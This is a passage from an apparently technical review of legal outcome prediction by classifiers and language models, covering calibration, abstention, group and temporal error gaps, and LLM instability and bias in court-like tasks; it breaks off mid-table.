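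The readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the 45 cases where they chose 4 or 5, they were right 60% of the time and Longformer 67%, a difference of three cases. Semo and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 17.5 points for the readers and 5.1 for Longformer, or 2.3 after a standard rescaling of the model's scores. The readers' figure depends on how one converts a rating of 4 into a probability. A low error does not prove skill, because a forecaster who gave every plaintiff a 54% chance on these 200 cases would have an error of almost zero.

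Lera and colleagues ran a much larger test on 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. They trained on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the latest 20%. They made a new forecast at each filing, using only documents filed before the outcome, and counted settlement as a separate outcome from a win or a loss for the plaintiff. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement.

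The system made its forecasts with gradient-boosted decision trees, an older method, rather than a fine-tuned transformer. A transformer encoder turned each filing into a vector so that software could find similar earlier cases, and a large language model extracted details such as the type of party. The trees used 98 such features. The most useful were the plaintiffs' success rates in the most similar resolved cases, which is close to how a lawyer would reason from experience.

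A model with only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party, was right 58% of the time. Adding the text, the similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as the file grew. This suggests that what decides the hard cases often never reaches the public file. About one forecast in twenty gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95% to 97% of those were right.

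### Brazilian appeals

de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, report the largest test of neural networks on pre-decision text. The cases come from federal small claims courts in six states of north-eastern Brazil. The claimants are mostly poor, the opponent is the federal government or one of its agencies, and about two thirds of the disputes concern social security or assistance benefits. The loser can appeal to a panel of three judges. The panel upholds the first ruling 79% of the time, and most appellants who lose must pay the other side's legal expenses, so a reliable forecast would save people money.

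The researchers extracted 765,602 appeals from more than three million lawsuits. Court clerks often record outcomes wrongly, so the researchers took each outcome from three places (the case record, the name of the file with the panel's ruling, and a text search of the ruling) and kept a case only if at least two agreed. They counted both full and partial reversals as "reverse" because either one spares the appellant the expenses.

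The models received only the full text of the first ruling, which the losing party has when deciding whether to appeal. The researchers trained the models on the 612,961 earliest appeals, decided up to March 2018, and randomly split the remaining appeals, decided up to April 2020, into 76,342 for tuning and 76,299 for testing. The models therefore learned only from earlier appeals, but the researchers chose the models' settings on cases from the same two years as the test, which gives a slight advantage over real use.

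The study compared three types of network. The first was ULMFiT, a recurrent network, which is an older design that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. One version read forwards, another read backwards, and a third combined the two. The second type was a hierarchical model, in which a Portuguese BERT read the chunks and a small recurrent network merged the results. The third was a Big Bird model that could read up to 7,680 tokens at once. Length matters because 86% of the rulings exceed 512 tokens.

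For the comparison with people, five federal judges and 17 judicial clerks predicted the outcomes of 690 of the appeals from the same text. They had on average 11 years of experience in the federal courts, eight of them in small claims courts. The MCC scores were:

| | Full test set | The experts' 690 cases | 99% interval on the 690 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and clerks | not tested | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
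| ULMFiT, forwards | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| ULMFiT, backwards | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| ULMFiT, combined | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| BERT with a recurrent network | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Big Bird | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.28 |

The best model had an MCC of 0.3688 on the full test set and 0.3367 on the 690 cases that the experts also assessed. The experts' MCC was 0.1253, so the model scored 2.7 times as high on the same cases. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino describe the model's score as almost three times the experts', but they use its score on the full test set.

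They also write that all the models beat the top of the experts' interval, 0.226. But on the shared cases Big Bird scored 0.19, well inside that interval. Three of the models have intervals entirely above the experts', so the general finding that software can outdo these experts holds up, though not for every model.

An MCC of 0.37 is still modest, not much better than the 0.33 of the classifier in the imaginary 1,000 appeals, which missed 60% of the reversals. The Brazilian models were also trained only on cases that somebody appealed, about a quarter of the total. People who accept the first ruling may have weaker grounds for appeal or less money, and the test doesn't show how well the forecasts would work for them.

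The recurrent network's better result is weaker evidence for its design than it seems, because the models were trained differently. The researchers gradually retrained all of ULMFiT's layers on the appeals but kept the two transformers frozen except for their last layer, presumably to save computation. They also trained Big Bird from scratch, whereas BERT came with pretrained Portuguese weights. A fully fine-tuned transformer might have done better.

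Only one expert read each of the 690 cases, so there is no way to tell whether the experts disagreed with one another or shared the same wrong expectations. The researchers recruited judges and clerks they knew to have the right experience, and each read as many cases as they liked, from 5 to 56. Pooling their answers also lowers the score if some experts expect reversals far more often than others, because a ruling's label then depends on who read it.

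### Why experts read well and forecast poorly

Legal experts who read Indian Supreme Court judgments without the final decision predicted the outcome correctly 94% of the time, but experts in the American and Brazilian tests did little better than chance. Law students who read summaries of UK tribunal cases also did worse than the best classifier.

The Indian experts had the court's reasoning in front of them. A judge who has rejected three of the appellant's four arguments and is turning to the last has nearly announced the result, and lawyers are trained to follow such arguments. Semo and colleagues make this point about the Indian study, but they wrongly say that the Brazilian experts also had the entire case description. The Brazilian experts had only the ruling under appeal, so their low score should be grouped with the American one.

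Complaints and lower-court rulings are also written to persuade, so an expert who reads one on its own sees a convincing case for one side and has to guess the other side's reply. In the Brazilian study, the experts didn't see the grounds of appeal, which a judge would normally read first.

A model can compensate with statistics. Semo and colleagues found that some areas of law correlate strongly with one of the two outcomes. In their example of an overtime claim, the model gave most weight to "flsa", the abbreviation of the Fair Labor Standards Act. It may have learned how often overtime suits settle, without assessing the strength of this one. Few lawyers know such rates across all kinds of class action, since most specialise. But a lawyer who handles only overtime claims already knows their settlement rate, so the forecast would be much less useful to them than the average accuracy suggests.

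The Brazilian models had a similar advantage, with more than 600,000 earlier outcomes to learn from. First-instance judges and clerks learn the results of appeals months later, if at all, and mixed in with thousands of other cases. If reversals depend partly on the type of benefit or on a change in the panels' approach, they can't see that by reading a single ruling carefully.

Lawyers also rarely make the kind of prediction these tests require. Medvedeva and McBride note that a lawyer's advice is seldom just "win" or "lose" and usually comes with conditions, for instance that the court accepts the client's account or that the law does not change. A lawyer can also ask the client for the missing document, or settle when the other side's evidence turns out to be strong, but someone labelling a complaint on a screen could do none of this.

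Lawyers may forecast poorly even under better conditions. Lera and colleagues cite several studies in which lawyers and litigants were overconfident about their own cases and parties who turned down a settlement often did worse at trial. Lawyers who work for one side have reasons for optimism that a neutral annotator doesn't have.

The tests therefore show that people forecast poorly when they read one document and have no data on past outcomes, and that software trained on many thousands of cases does somewhat better. The tests don't compare a model with a lawyer who has the whole file. A fairer test would give the experts the outcome statistics the model learned from, let them read what they would read in practice, and assign several of them to each case so that their combined forecast could also be scored.

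## Tests of confidence and abstention

A classifier that is right 70% of the time may be nearly always right about some kinds of case and no better than chance on others, so a lawyer can't judge from the overall figure how far to trust its answer about one client. A worker whose claim is of a kind the classifier predicts poorly could give up a good case by relying on the 70% figure, so she needs a measure of confidence for her own case.

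BERT's softmax layer gives every label a probability, which can serve as a confidence score, but these probabilities are usually too high. If the correct label of a training case already has a probability of 90%, raising it to 99% still cuts the training loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing it up. A large network can push nearly all its training cases towards 100%. It then gives similar scores to new cases, on which it makes many more mistakes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), a study of software that matches records, reports that a 2017 paper by Guo and others found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, and that later tests found smaller but still noticeable calibration errors in BERT and RoBERTa. So a softmax score of 99%, like the one in the abstract of the Chennai study, is weak evidence that the answer is right.

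### Measuring and repairing calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier's predictions fall into two bins, one with 600 cases, an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other with 400 cases, an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

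Court classifiers can be badly calibrated. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) trained a hierarchical Legal-BERT to predict which of an applicant's allegations the European Court of Human Rights had upheld, and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.8 points.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It divides the raw scores by a constant T before softmax, with T chosen on held-out cases. The first section's example had raw scores of 1.2 for win, 2.0 for lose and −0.5 for other, which gave "lose" a probability of 65%. With T = 2, "lose" gets 51% and still comes first, so the prediction doesn't change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Xu and colleagues' model to 3.0 points without changing its F1. One of the temperatures they used was 5.5, which turns a confidence of 99% in a yes-or-no answer into 70%.

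A classifier with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still produce confidence scores that are useless to a lawyer. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case has an ECE of zero. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction uses this difference to decide which cases the model should answer. A confidence function assigns each case a number, such as the highest softmax probability. If the number is above a threshold, the model answers. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those cases.

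Suppose a classifier would get 700 of 1,000 cases right, but its user lets it answer only the 600 in which it has the highest confidence, and it gets 80% of those right. Coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 60%, and risk, the error rate on those cases, falls from 30% to 20%. The classifier would have been right on 55% of the other 400 cases, so abstaining avoids 180 errors but also leaves people to label 220 cases that it would have labelled correctly.

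The overall result depends on how accurately people decide the 400 cases the classifier leaves to them. If they get 75% right, the total rises from 700 correct answers to 780. If they only match the 53.5% that legal experts and students scored on US complaints, the total is 694, slightly worse than letting the classifier answer everything.

The confidence threshold should depend on the cost of an error. Under the rule in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a case is automated only if the confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%. At that ratio, the 120 errors in the example would cost as much as 1,200 reviews, so having people review all 600 cases would be cheaper. The rule assumes the confidence is calibrated and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

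Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and a smaller area under it is better. If a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 judgments right, a random confidence function gives a flat curve at 30% risk, with an area of 0.30. A perfect confidence function ranks all 700 right answers above the 300 wrong ones and gives an area of about 0.05.

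The area also shrinks when the classifier gets more accurate. To judge the confidence function alone, researchers can pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate how often the wrong one has the higher confidence. This share, called refinement, is 0% for a perfect function and 50% for a random one. In the example, it would be about 36% if confidence were random within each of the groups of 600 and 400.

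### Which design choices help

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of abstention in legal text processing. They used LexGLUE's human rights cases, with its split by date, and treated each of 14 articles of the Convention as a separate yes-or-no question. They tested all 80 combinations of five pretrained models, four confidence functions and four training losses on each of three tasks, and trained each model five times.

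The first confidence function was the softmax score. The other three relied on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and is normally used only during training. Santosh and colleagues left it on after training, ran each case ten times and looked at how much the answers varied. The most elaborate function, BALD, gives the highest uncertainty when individual runs are confident but contradict one another.

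One of the added losses penalises the model whenever a case with a larger error gets a higher confidence than a case with a smaller error. The table shows refinement on the task of naming the violated articles, so lower is better:

| | Softmax | Dropout (BALD) | Softmax, with penalty | Dropout (BALD), with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.9% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| InCaseLawBERT (Indian and US cases) | 12.5% | 9.2% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
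| LegalBERT | 14.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| LexLM-base (several countries) | 13.1% | 8.8% | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| LexLM-large (the same text) | 18.6% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 6.4% |

Dropout beat softmax for every model, with and without the penalty, but it takes ten times the computation for each case. This matters little for one client's case but a good deal when sorting a million judgments.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker. Santosh and colleagues recommend it as the best way to balance accuracy and confidence, and report that it improved every measure on average. But the table shows that it made three of the five models worse with softmax confidence. Averaged over all models and confidence functions on this task, it reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by only 3%, while switching from softmax to BALD with ordinary training reduced the area by 35%.

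The larger LexLM model was the most overconfident of the five under softmax, and its macro-F1 was no higher than the smaller version's on this task (56.4 against 56.8). With dropout, this overconfidence disappeared, and the larger model ranked its answers slightly better than the smaller one. So a bigger model need not be a worse choice for abstention if its user doesn't rely on softmax.

These results probably make abstention look easier than it is for a win-or-lose question. Five of the 14 articles were violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases, so a model can confidently answer "no" for them and nearly always be right without learning much about the case.

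### Cases on which judges disagreed

Some cases are hard because the law is unsettled, and no amount of training data would make their outcomes certain. The human rights court publishes its judges' votes, so Xu and colleagues could check whether the model had more trouble with cases that divided the judges. About 7% of the 17,604 allegations in their dataset ended in a split vote. About 60% of the split votes in the court's seven-judge chambers were 6–1.

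The model did worse on split votes than on unanimous ones, with an F1 of 53.7 against 69.3 and an ECE of 29.9 points against 23.3. Xu and colleagues also measured how much reading the facts raised the log probability of the correct answer, compared with a model trained without any text. On split votes the average gain was slightly below zero, so the facts did not help there.

However, among the split votes, the model's difficulty with a case was not measurably related to how divided the judges were (correlation −0.07). The test had only 112 split votes, and the degree of disagreement varied little because many were 6–1.

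They then tried training on the vote shares, so that a 6–1 vote for a violation became a target of 86% instead of 100%. On split votes, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes fell only from 41.0 to 40.7 points, and F1 dropped to 46.2. Temperature scaling reduced the distance on split votes to 28.3 points but increased it on unanimous votes from 25.1 to 37.2, because it pulls every probability towards 50%. A model can therefore have a low ECE and still give no useful sign that a case would split the bench.

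### BayesJudge

The model in *BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) extends the dropout method. It transforms its input with a kernel, a function that can bring out non-linear patterns, and its dropout rate follows a probability distribution instead of being fixed. The paper evaluates the model with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

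On the 2019 human rights dataset, the new method made almost no difference when the models had all the training data. BERT's Brier score went from 0.138 to 0.137 and Legal-BERT's from 0.140 to 0.139. With 15 training examples, Legal-BERT's score improved from 0.215 to 0.200. Azam and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes overconfident as the data grow, which limits its use for courts with thousands of published judgments.

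In their abstract, Azam and colleagues report a much larger gain in accuracy, of up to 27%. It comes from a different step, tested on a second dataset of 2,400 statements, some of which overrule an earlier decision. They picked out the passages on which the model was least certain, had ChatGPT rewrite them at greater length in more legal language, and ran the model again. The gain of up to 27% applies only to those passages.

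Paraphrasing the test passages in the other direction, into simpler English, lowered Legal-BERT's F1 with the new method from 0.979 to 0.911 and worsened its Brier score from 0.022 to 0.073. A confidence score can therefore partly reflect how much a text sounds like the training data. This is a problem for anyone using such a model on a claim form that a worker wrote without a lawyer.

### Confidence of language models

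A user can ask a prompted language model how confident it is, but the answers are unreliable in general-purpose tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

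In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), three chatbots gave verdicts on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 scenarios, Perplexity in 9 and ChatGPT in 4. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which John and colleagues note may have raised the ratings.

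Saka, who works at a legal AI company, ran a test closer to outcome prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts sections of 200 LexGLUE cases, half of them violations, and estimated the probability of a violation. Their expected calibration errors were 15.8 and 20.5 points. They ranked the cases about as well as a model that only counted words, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.85 against 0.84 for the word-counting model. Claude would have had to abstain on nearly every case to reach 95% accuracy on the rest.

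Saka also had the models score each paragraph, then combined the scores with Bayes' rule, starting from the court's 90% violation rate. This raised the ECE to about 46 points. In one case where the court had found a violation, Claude's scores for the nine paragraphs ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, all leaning towards a violation. But the formula treats any score below 0.90 as evidence against a violation, and the combined probability was 12%. A plain average of the scores would have given 79%.

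The study's main result is a system that answers only when it can keep errors below a chosen limit. At a limit of 5%, it was right in 96.8% of the cases it answered and abstained on 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. These figures make the system look better than it is, because it answered only 14% of the cases. Abstaining on a random 86% would have caught 86% of the errors, and always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of all 1,000 cases. The test used the word-count scores because the language models had scored only 200 cases.

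The error rate on non-violations, the rarer outcome, also exceeded the limit in 46% of random splits of the data. More data would help, but a lot is needed. Even if a system makes no errors, it takes 59 answered cases to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, and only one case in ten here is a non-violation.

A model that abstains more readily can also reject right answers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which of several holdings a US court had cited a case for. Demir removed the right answer from 1,670 questions, so that "none of these" became correct. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so in only 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where one of the listed holdings was right. The language models made that mistake less than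 8% of the time.

### What abstention cannot fix

Abstention relies on low confidence to flag bad predictions, so it misses high-confidence errors. A model trained on the 2019 human rights data can predict a non-violation with high confidence because the facts contain the word "represented". Dropout won't necessarily reveal this, since all ten runs may rely on the same word. Calibration on held-out cases from the same source won't reveal it either, because the shortcut works just as well there. If court staff change their template, or the model is given applications that nobody has edited yet, the errors appear and the confidence may stay high. A user therefore has to choose the threshold using the kind of document that the model will classify in practice.

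Some evidence suggests that confidence can be a useful guide to accuracy on such documents. In the US civil cases that Lera and colleagues studied, forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were nearly always right. However, business, intellectual-property and property disputes were among the least predictable, and cases that lasted longer were harder to predict from the outset. A system that abstains on uncertain cases would therefore tend to leave people the longest-running and most complicated ones.

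Abstention can affect how much time staff spend on each case. Suppose a court's staff spend 20 minutes on each of 600 easy cases and 45 minutes on each of 400 hard ones, or 500 hours in total. If a model classifies the easy cases and abstains on the hard ones, staff still need 300 hours. A manager who sees that the model handles 60% of cases might cut staff time by 60%, to 200 hours, which leaves 30 minutes for each hard case instead of 45. Those cases would then get less attention than before the court bought the software, even if the model abstained on exactly the right ones.

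## Error rates over time, across regions and between groups of litigants

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 decisions, 900 under settled law and 100 under a statute that took effect after its training data ended. If it gets 80% of the first group right and 40% of the second, its overall accuracy is 76%. That figure hides the fact that the classifier does worse than a coin toss on cases under the new statute. It can also hide low accuracy for people from one region, speakers of a minority language, or people with unusual types of case. Researchers can find such failures only by scoring each group separately, which requires data on who the litigants are and where their cases come from.

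### The Swiss benchmark

*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) presents a dataset of 85,268 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020, with 49,882 in German, 31,094 in French and 4,292 in Italian. Each decision is labelled with its year, area of law and canton of origin, so error rates can be compared across all three, which few datasets allow. The model takes the facts section as input and predicts whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. The court's staff draft the facts together with the reasons, often in a way that supports them, so the task is outcome categorisation rather than forecasting.

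Niklaus and colleagues removed about 40% of the decisions from the dataset. They left out appeals that the court found inadmissible or struck off, because the facts seldom mention the formal grounds for those outcomes. They also left out appeals with a mixed result on the main request. The scores therefore don't apply to a person whose appeal might fail because it was filed late.

The test cases date from 2017 to 2020, later than any case used for training or tuning. The court dismissed about 80% of them. A program that always answers "dismissed" has a macro-F1 of about 45 out of 100 in each language. A hierarchical BERT pretrained on the relevant language reached 68.5 in German, 70.2 in French and 57.1 in Italian. In all three languages, its accuracy was lower than that of always answering "dismissed" (77% against 80% in German), partly because the researchers had repeated the approved appeals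 in training to give them more weight.

The Italian result is a clear example of a model that errs more for one group. The model had only 3,072 Italian training cases, compared with 35,452 in German. Its Italian score also had a standard deviation of 6.1 points between training runs, so an Italian-speaking litigant's prediction could depend on which run the developer kept.

The differences between areas of law are even larger. These are the German results for the hierarchical model:

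| Area of law | Appeals approved | Accuracy of always "dismissed" | Model's accuracy | Model's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 21.0% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 82.6 |
| Social | 19.3% | 80.7% | 75.4% | 69.4 |
| Civil | 16.5% | 83.5% | 78.9% | 65.9 |
| Public | 20.6% | 79.4% | 64.8% | 53.7 |

Criminal law is the only area where the model is more accurate than a program that predicts dismissal for every case. In public law, its macro-F1 is not far above 50, the score that random guessing gets on the German cases as a whole. The overall score of 68.5 is a poor measure of the model's performance in either area.

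Legal experts told the researchers that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform, with fewer surprising judgments. The facts may also be more informative, since clerks estimated that they spend 45% of their drafting time on the facts in criminal cases, compared with about 10% in other areas. However, a longer and more careful account also gives the drafter more opportunity to describe the facts in a way that favours the result, so part of the model's advantage in criminal cases could be leakage.

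Long cases are also harder to classify. A version of BERT extended to 2,048 tokens had a macro-F1 of 72.2 on German cases of up to 512 tokens, 63.4 on those of 513 to 1,024, and 60.2 on those of 1,025 to 2,048. The model could process all of these texts in full, so truncation can't explain the decline. Longer facts probably mean more complicated disputes. Only 94 of the 9,725 German test cases were longer than 2,048 tokens. The score on them was about 50 or lower, but they are too few to affect the average much.

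Scores on the French cases range from 59.2 for Bern to 74.2 for Jura. Niklaus and colleagues found no link with the number of training cases or the approval rate, and they leave open whether the differences are coincidental. For Bern, chance is a likely explanation. The dataset has 469 French cases from the canton, of which 332 were used for training, leaving at most 137 for testing. With an approval rate of 9.5%, no more than 13 of those appeals can have succeeded, so classifying one or two cases differently would move the score by several points. A gap between cantons may therefore be noise, and a real gap may go unnoticed in a canton with few cases.

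In a follow-up, *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), Nina Baumgartner, Joel Niklaus and others tested whether the models rely on the right parts of the text. Lawyers marked the passages that supported or opposed the outcome in 108 cases across the three languages. Models that predicted better did not necessarily agree more with the lawyers. The researchers also inserted the names of different lower courts into the facts and found that this influenced the predictions. An appellant's forecast could thus depend on which lower court had ruled, even if nothing else about the case changed.

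### Changes over time

The Swiss scores hardly changed over the test period. The hierarchical model's macro-F1 on German-language cases was 69.5 in 2017, 67.6 in 2018, 68.3 in 2019 and 68.5 in 2020. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino also found no drift over two years of Brazilian appeals, meaning no decline in performance caused by the cases or the law becoming different from the training data.

Two findings of stable performance over short periods offer limited reassurance. The human rights classifiers whose performance fell sharply on judgments from 2020 had scored well on those from the previous four years. A court can go for years without a change that affects the model's performance and then rewrite its template or reverse its approach.

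A classifier can become less accurate as courts change how they decide cases. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites justice ministry figures showing that Czech courts gave the mother sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while custody for both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A program that always predicted sole custody for the mother would have lost 22 percentage points of accuracy. A trained classifier would probably lose less because it uses the facts of each case, but it would still have learned from decisions that judges now make less often.

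On 1 January 2026, Czech law stopped distinguishing between sole, alternating and joint care. Judges now set the share of time that the child spends with each parent. The classifier's labels therefore no longer correspond to anything the court decides. Retraining has to wait until there are enough new decisions, and the old model is least suitable for families whose cases are decided in the meantime.

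### Standard remedies for group gaps

Niklaus and colleagues suggested training methods that protect the group for which the model performs worst, and Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) tested several in *FairLex*. This benchmark uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss court and Chinese criminal courts. It compares performance across groups defined by gender, age, region, language and area of law, although not every dataset records every attribute.

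Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all cases, so a large group counts for more than a small one. One alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight in training to the group on which the model is currently doing worst. Another, adversarial removal, tries to erase information about the group from the model's internal representation of the case, much as Santosh and colleagues did with distracting words.

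Marked gaps between groups remained in many of the settings, and none of the methods closed them consistently. The reasons the groups differ help explain why. Giving a small group more weight in training can help if the model was fitted mainly to larger groups, but it can't supply arguments missing from a short facts section or make an unsettled area of law predictable. Removing information about the canton from the model's representation would not add any training cases in Italian either.

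### Does the judge change the result?

Two litigants with similar cases may also get different results because they appear before different judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases, because it lists factors to consider without ranking them.

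Each of the 13 presiding judges with the most rulings had a separate model, trained only on that judge's past rulings. A general model was trained on the 11,975 rulings by other judges. Llama 3.3, a large language model, turned each judgment into a list of features, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and whether a parent lived near the school. Three older kinds of classifier, none of them transformers, then used these features to predict whether the child would live with the mother, with the father or with both.

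The abstract compares a macro-F1 of 92.85 for the best single-judge model with 82.63 for the general model. But these scores come from different test sets, the first with 63 rulings by one judge and the second with 2,376 rulings by many judges. When Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data, the single-judge model's score fell to 86.54.

A fairer comparison gives the single-judge model and the general model the same judge's test cases:

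| Type of classifier | Judges for whom the single-judge model did better | Average advantage in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | about 5 points |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | about 3 points |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | about 6 points |

The single-judge models usually performed better, despite having roughly 15 to 40 times less training data. Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism, the view that outcomes depend on the judge as well as the law.

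The single-judge model's advantage may be partly an artefact of how the rulings were split. Each child in a family counts as a separate ruling, and the 18,937 rulings come from 10,306 cases. Zambrano set aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing, but does not describe keeping siblings together. If one sibling's ruling was in the training set and another's in the test set, the single-judge model had been trained on almost the same facts and result. The general model was trained on other judges' cases, so it had no such overlap. That overlap would give the single-judge model an advantage even if all judges decided alike.

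Most of the judges also sat in only one city, so a single-judge model may have learned local practice or the circumstances of local families. Of two judges in Lyon, one placed the child with the mother in 75% of rulings and the other in 65%. Their periods overlapped only partly and their cases may have differed, but a ten-point gap within one court suggests that the city doesn't fully explain the differences between judges.

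Zambrano describes a 2020 study that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. A Chinese study trained a separate model on each province's criminal cases, gave all the models the same test cases, and found that the predicted sentences differed significantly between models.

A classifier that ignores the judge gives each parent roughly an average over judges. If one judge grants a type of request 75% of the time and another 55%, and they hear equally many cases, a forecast of 65% is perfectly calibrated overall but ten points off for every parent. The parent can't correct it without knowing who will hear the case. French law forbids reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with code words.

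In the same study, removing all the features about parental behaviour, including violence, neglect and addiction, barely changed the general random forest's macro-F1 (0.80 without them, 0.79 with them). Violence by the father appears in only about 7% of the rulings, so a model could be useless in those cases and still have the same score as one that handles them well. Anyone who plans to use a custody classifier would have to test it separately on cases involving violence.

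### Language models that give different answers to the same question

A trained classifier with fixed weights normally returns the same label each time it receives the same text, but a large language model asked to decide a case may not. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave leading models of the time the facts and both sides' arguments for 500 questions drawn from real US cases, and asked who should win. When they repeated an identical question, the models sometimes picked a different winner, even at a temperature of zero.

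In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a model's decision also depends on the quality of the advocacy. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then acted as the judge and read one argument for each side.

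Every advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of the arguments. The more persuasive of two advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the model acting as judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

This is not necessarily a fault, because a judge has to listen to the parties, and a case that divided appeal judges has no agreed right answer. The problem is that models and human readers can differ on which arguments are persuasive. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, but the models acting as judges consistently found it the least persuasive. Both the models and the graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest. A litigant who drafts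 a submission with an older model may therefore be at a disadvantage before a model judge that they would not face with a human reader.

Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments without changing the content, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. They attribute this to an effect of order beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but for some models that inconsistency may be enough to explain it. When asked to decide without any arguments, GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting gave its more common answer 89% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 20% of the time. Swapping the order changed its answer in only 14% of trials. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, two runs could disagree up to 6% of the time and swapping the order changed the answer in 18% of trials, so the order probably did matter. The comparison is rough because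 a model may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to read.

One-sided arguments had a stronger effect on most of the smaller and open-weight models. The researchers first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 93%. If a tribunal used a model like Qwen3-32B when one side had not replied, the other side would have a large advantage.

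Models can also be unaffected by something that sways human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy swayed the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent, as law students had done. This was one case, but it suggests that a prompted language model won't necessarily reproduce the habits of human judges, though a classifier trained on those judges' decisions might.

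### Mothers and fathers in a Czech custody case

Harašta and colleagues tested another legally irrelevant influence, the parent's gender. They described a Czech divorce to four language models and asked how the parents should share the children's care. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. Each prompt described a problem with one parent, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence or moving the children to Prague without consent. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

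Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so a model might have legitimate reasons to give that parent more time. The gap between Adam and Eve therefore has to be compared with the gap between Parent1 and Parent2. The table shows the average share of care that the models gave to the parent with the problem:

| | Adam | Eve | Gap | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
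| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 | 32.8% | 31.8% | −1.1 |
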